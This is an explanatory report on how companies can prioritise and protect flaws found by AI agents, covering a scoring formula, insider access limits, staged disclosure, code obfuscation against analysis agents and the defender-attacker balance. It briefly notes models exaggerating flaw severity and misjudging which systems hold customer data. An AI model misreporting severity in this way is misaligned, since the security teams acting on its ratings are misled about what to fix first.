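Severity is the flaw's standard technical rating multiplied by ten. The asset score depends on where the affected system is and what it holds. It is 100 if the system faces the internet and holds customer data, and 25 if it is internal and holds nothing sensitive. The threat score is 100 if relevant attackers already use the flaw, 75 if a working demonstration exists or agents can easily exploit that type of flaw, and 25 if an attack is only theoretical and would be very complex. The weights are examples that each company can change.

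Suppose the online shop finds a flaw of severity 80 in its public ordering system, which holds customer data, and someone has published a demonstration. The flaw scores 16 + 40 + 30 = 86. A flaw of severity 98 in an internal system with nothing sensitive and only a theoretical attack scores 19.6 + 10 + 10 = 39.6. The shop should repair the ordering system first, even though the other flaw has a higher technical rating.

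This formula limits the effect of models exaggerating severity. Rating a flaw 80 instead of 50 adds only six points. But mistaking an internal system for one that faces the internet and holds customer data, the kind of error Okta described, adds 30. Companies should therefore take the asset score from their own records, not the model.

The example scores are less suitable for insider threats. An employee can already reach many internal systems, and the system with the severity score of 98 might hold the shop's fraud detection code. If the shop therefore raised the asset score to 75, and raised the threat score to 75 because agents can now exploit such flaws, the total would double to 79.6. As agents improve, more flaws will qualify for a threat score of 75, and the threat score will be less useful for separating urgent flaws from the rest.

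### Protecting the list of unfixed flaws

A company that searches its code thoroughly creates a list of flaws that a dishonest employee could exploit or sell. The list stays valuable as long as it includes flaws the company hasn't fixed.

Anthropic protects its own list by releasing information in stages (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Until someone tells the maintainer about a flaw, the public ledger shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash. Once the maintainer has the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the report.

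This keeps the details from the public, but a company also has to keep them from most of its own staff. The simplest way is to show each team only the flaws in its own code. Suppose the company has 200 developers in 50 teams of four, and 500 unfixed flaws spread evenly across the teams. If everyone can read the whole list, any developer could leak all 500. If each team sees only its own ten, only four developers know about any given flaw. The security team still needs the whole list, so the company should record every time someone opens or exports it. Working exploits need tighter limits than descriptions, because they save a buyer more work.

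The same limits have to cover recordings like Okta's, which can contain both confidential code and unfinished leads. Each of Bank of America's 1,000 contractors presumably needs to see the flaws they repair, so a company that hires many people to clear its backlog also has more insiders who know what is in it. ProPublica was able to view the Microsoft recording, which shows how easily such knowledge can leave a company. That disclosure served the public, though, and ProPublica reported totals, not instructions for an attack.

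Restricting the list isn't enough if the repairs are visible. A developer who can read a repository can see a security fix before customers receive it and use an agent to work out what flaw it repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument about open-source projects, that agents can turn public clues into working exploits while the details are supposedly still private. A company can prepare fixes in a separate, restricted repository and merge them just before release. This delays other developers' work a little, so it makes sense only for flaws that would do real harm.

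Since 26 October, the curl project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). This lets more people help assess and fix them, but gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Stenberg accepts that risk because the maintainers are overloaded and the flaws are minor. This is a reasonable choice for code that anyone can already search with an agent. A company with confidential code gains more from secrecy because outsiders can't search that code.

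### Making code harder for agents to analyse

Web applications send JavaScript to every user's browser, so some companies can't keep their code confidential. Tian and colleagues tested a tool that rewrites such programs to mislead agents. Four agents found between 52.0% and 60.7% fewer flaws in the rewritten programs, which passed all the projects' own tests, took 11% longer to run and were 37% larger. A conventional tool for disguising code more than doubled the running time and size, and its output failed some of the tests.

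The tool doesn't remove the flaws, however, and the agents still found at least 39% of those they had found before. It also offers no protection if the attacker has the original code, as an employee or a thief might. The company still needs to repair the flaws, but the tool can delay outsiders in the meantime.

Rewritten code could also hide flaws from auditors. A customer's security team might examine a product before purchase and miss a flaw that its agent would have found in the original code. An independent researcher might miss a flaw they would otherwise have reported. A dishonest supplier could rewrite code to conceal a flaw it had planted. Honest suppliers can reduce these problems by giving auditors the original code under a confidentiality agreement.

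### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Anthropic expects defenders to gain most in the long run because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release a product. For now, people can find flaws much faster than they can repair them. Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned in March that AI was widening this gap and leaving many organisations more exposed (Sivesind, 2026, *The AI Asymmetry*). Alex Stamos, the former head of security at Facebook, told The Information that defenders had an early lead partly because they had more money, but that attackers were catching up.

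An example shows why the speed of repairs matters. Suppose a product has 20 serious flaws. The owner's agents find 16, and its engineers repair eight before an attacker searches the code. If the attacker's agent has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining 12, it will find about six. Finding all 20 flaws would help little if the engineers still repaired only half, because ten would remain and the attacker would find about five. Repairing all of the original 16 would leave four, and the attacker would find about two.

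Even then, the attacker would have a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw. Defenders therefore need to remove nearly all serious flaws or have other protections, such as separate networks and limited permissions, that stop an attacker who has found one.

Defenders can remove nearly all flaws only if the supply dwindles. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the flood of patches prompted by AI has peaked. But they also cite a warning from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, that a larger wave is months away and will leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Stenberg doubts that agents will run out of things to report, because curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways. Few of those combinations would matter in practice, so the supply of serious flaws could still shrink while reports keep arriving.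 New code, much of it now written by agents, also adds flaws.

VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic found and knows of only two that attackers have used. This gives defenders some reassurance, but it offers little evidence about the flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves, because a defender found these 442 first and often patched them.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on the product. Defenders are likely to do best with online services whose owners have enough engineers to fix flaws, because each fix protects every customer as soon as the owner installs it. Attackers are likely to do best against old devices that nobody updates and widely used software that a few volunteers maintain.

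Insiders weaken the owner's position in either case, because they can run the same agents on the same code. The owner can still repair flaws in the product, but a repair helps only if it comes before an insider uses or sells the flaw.
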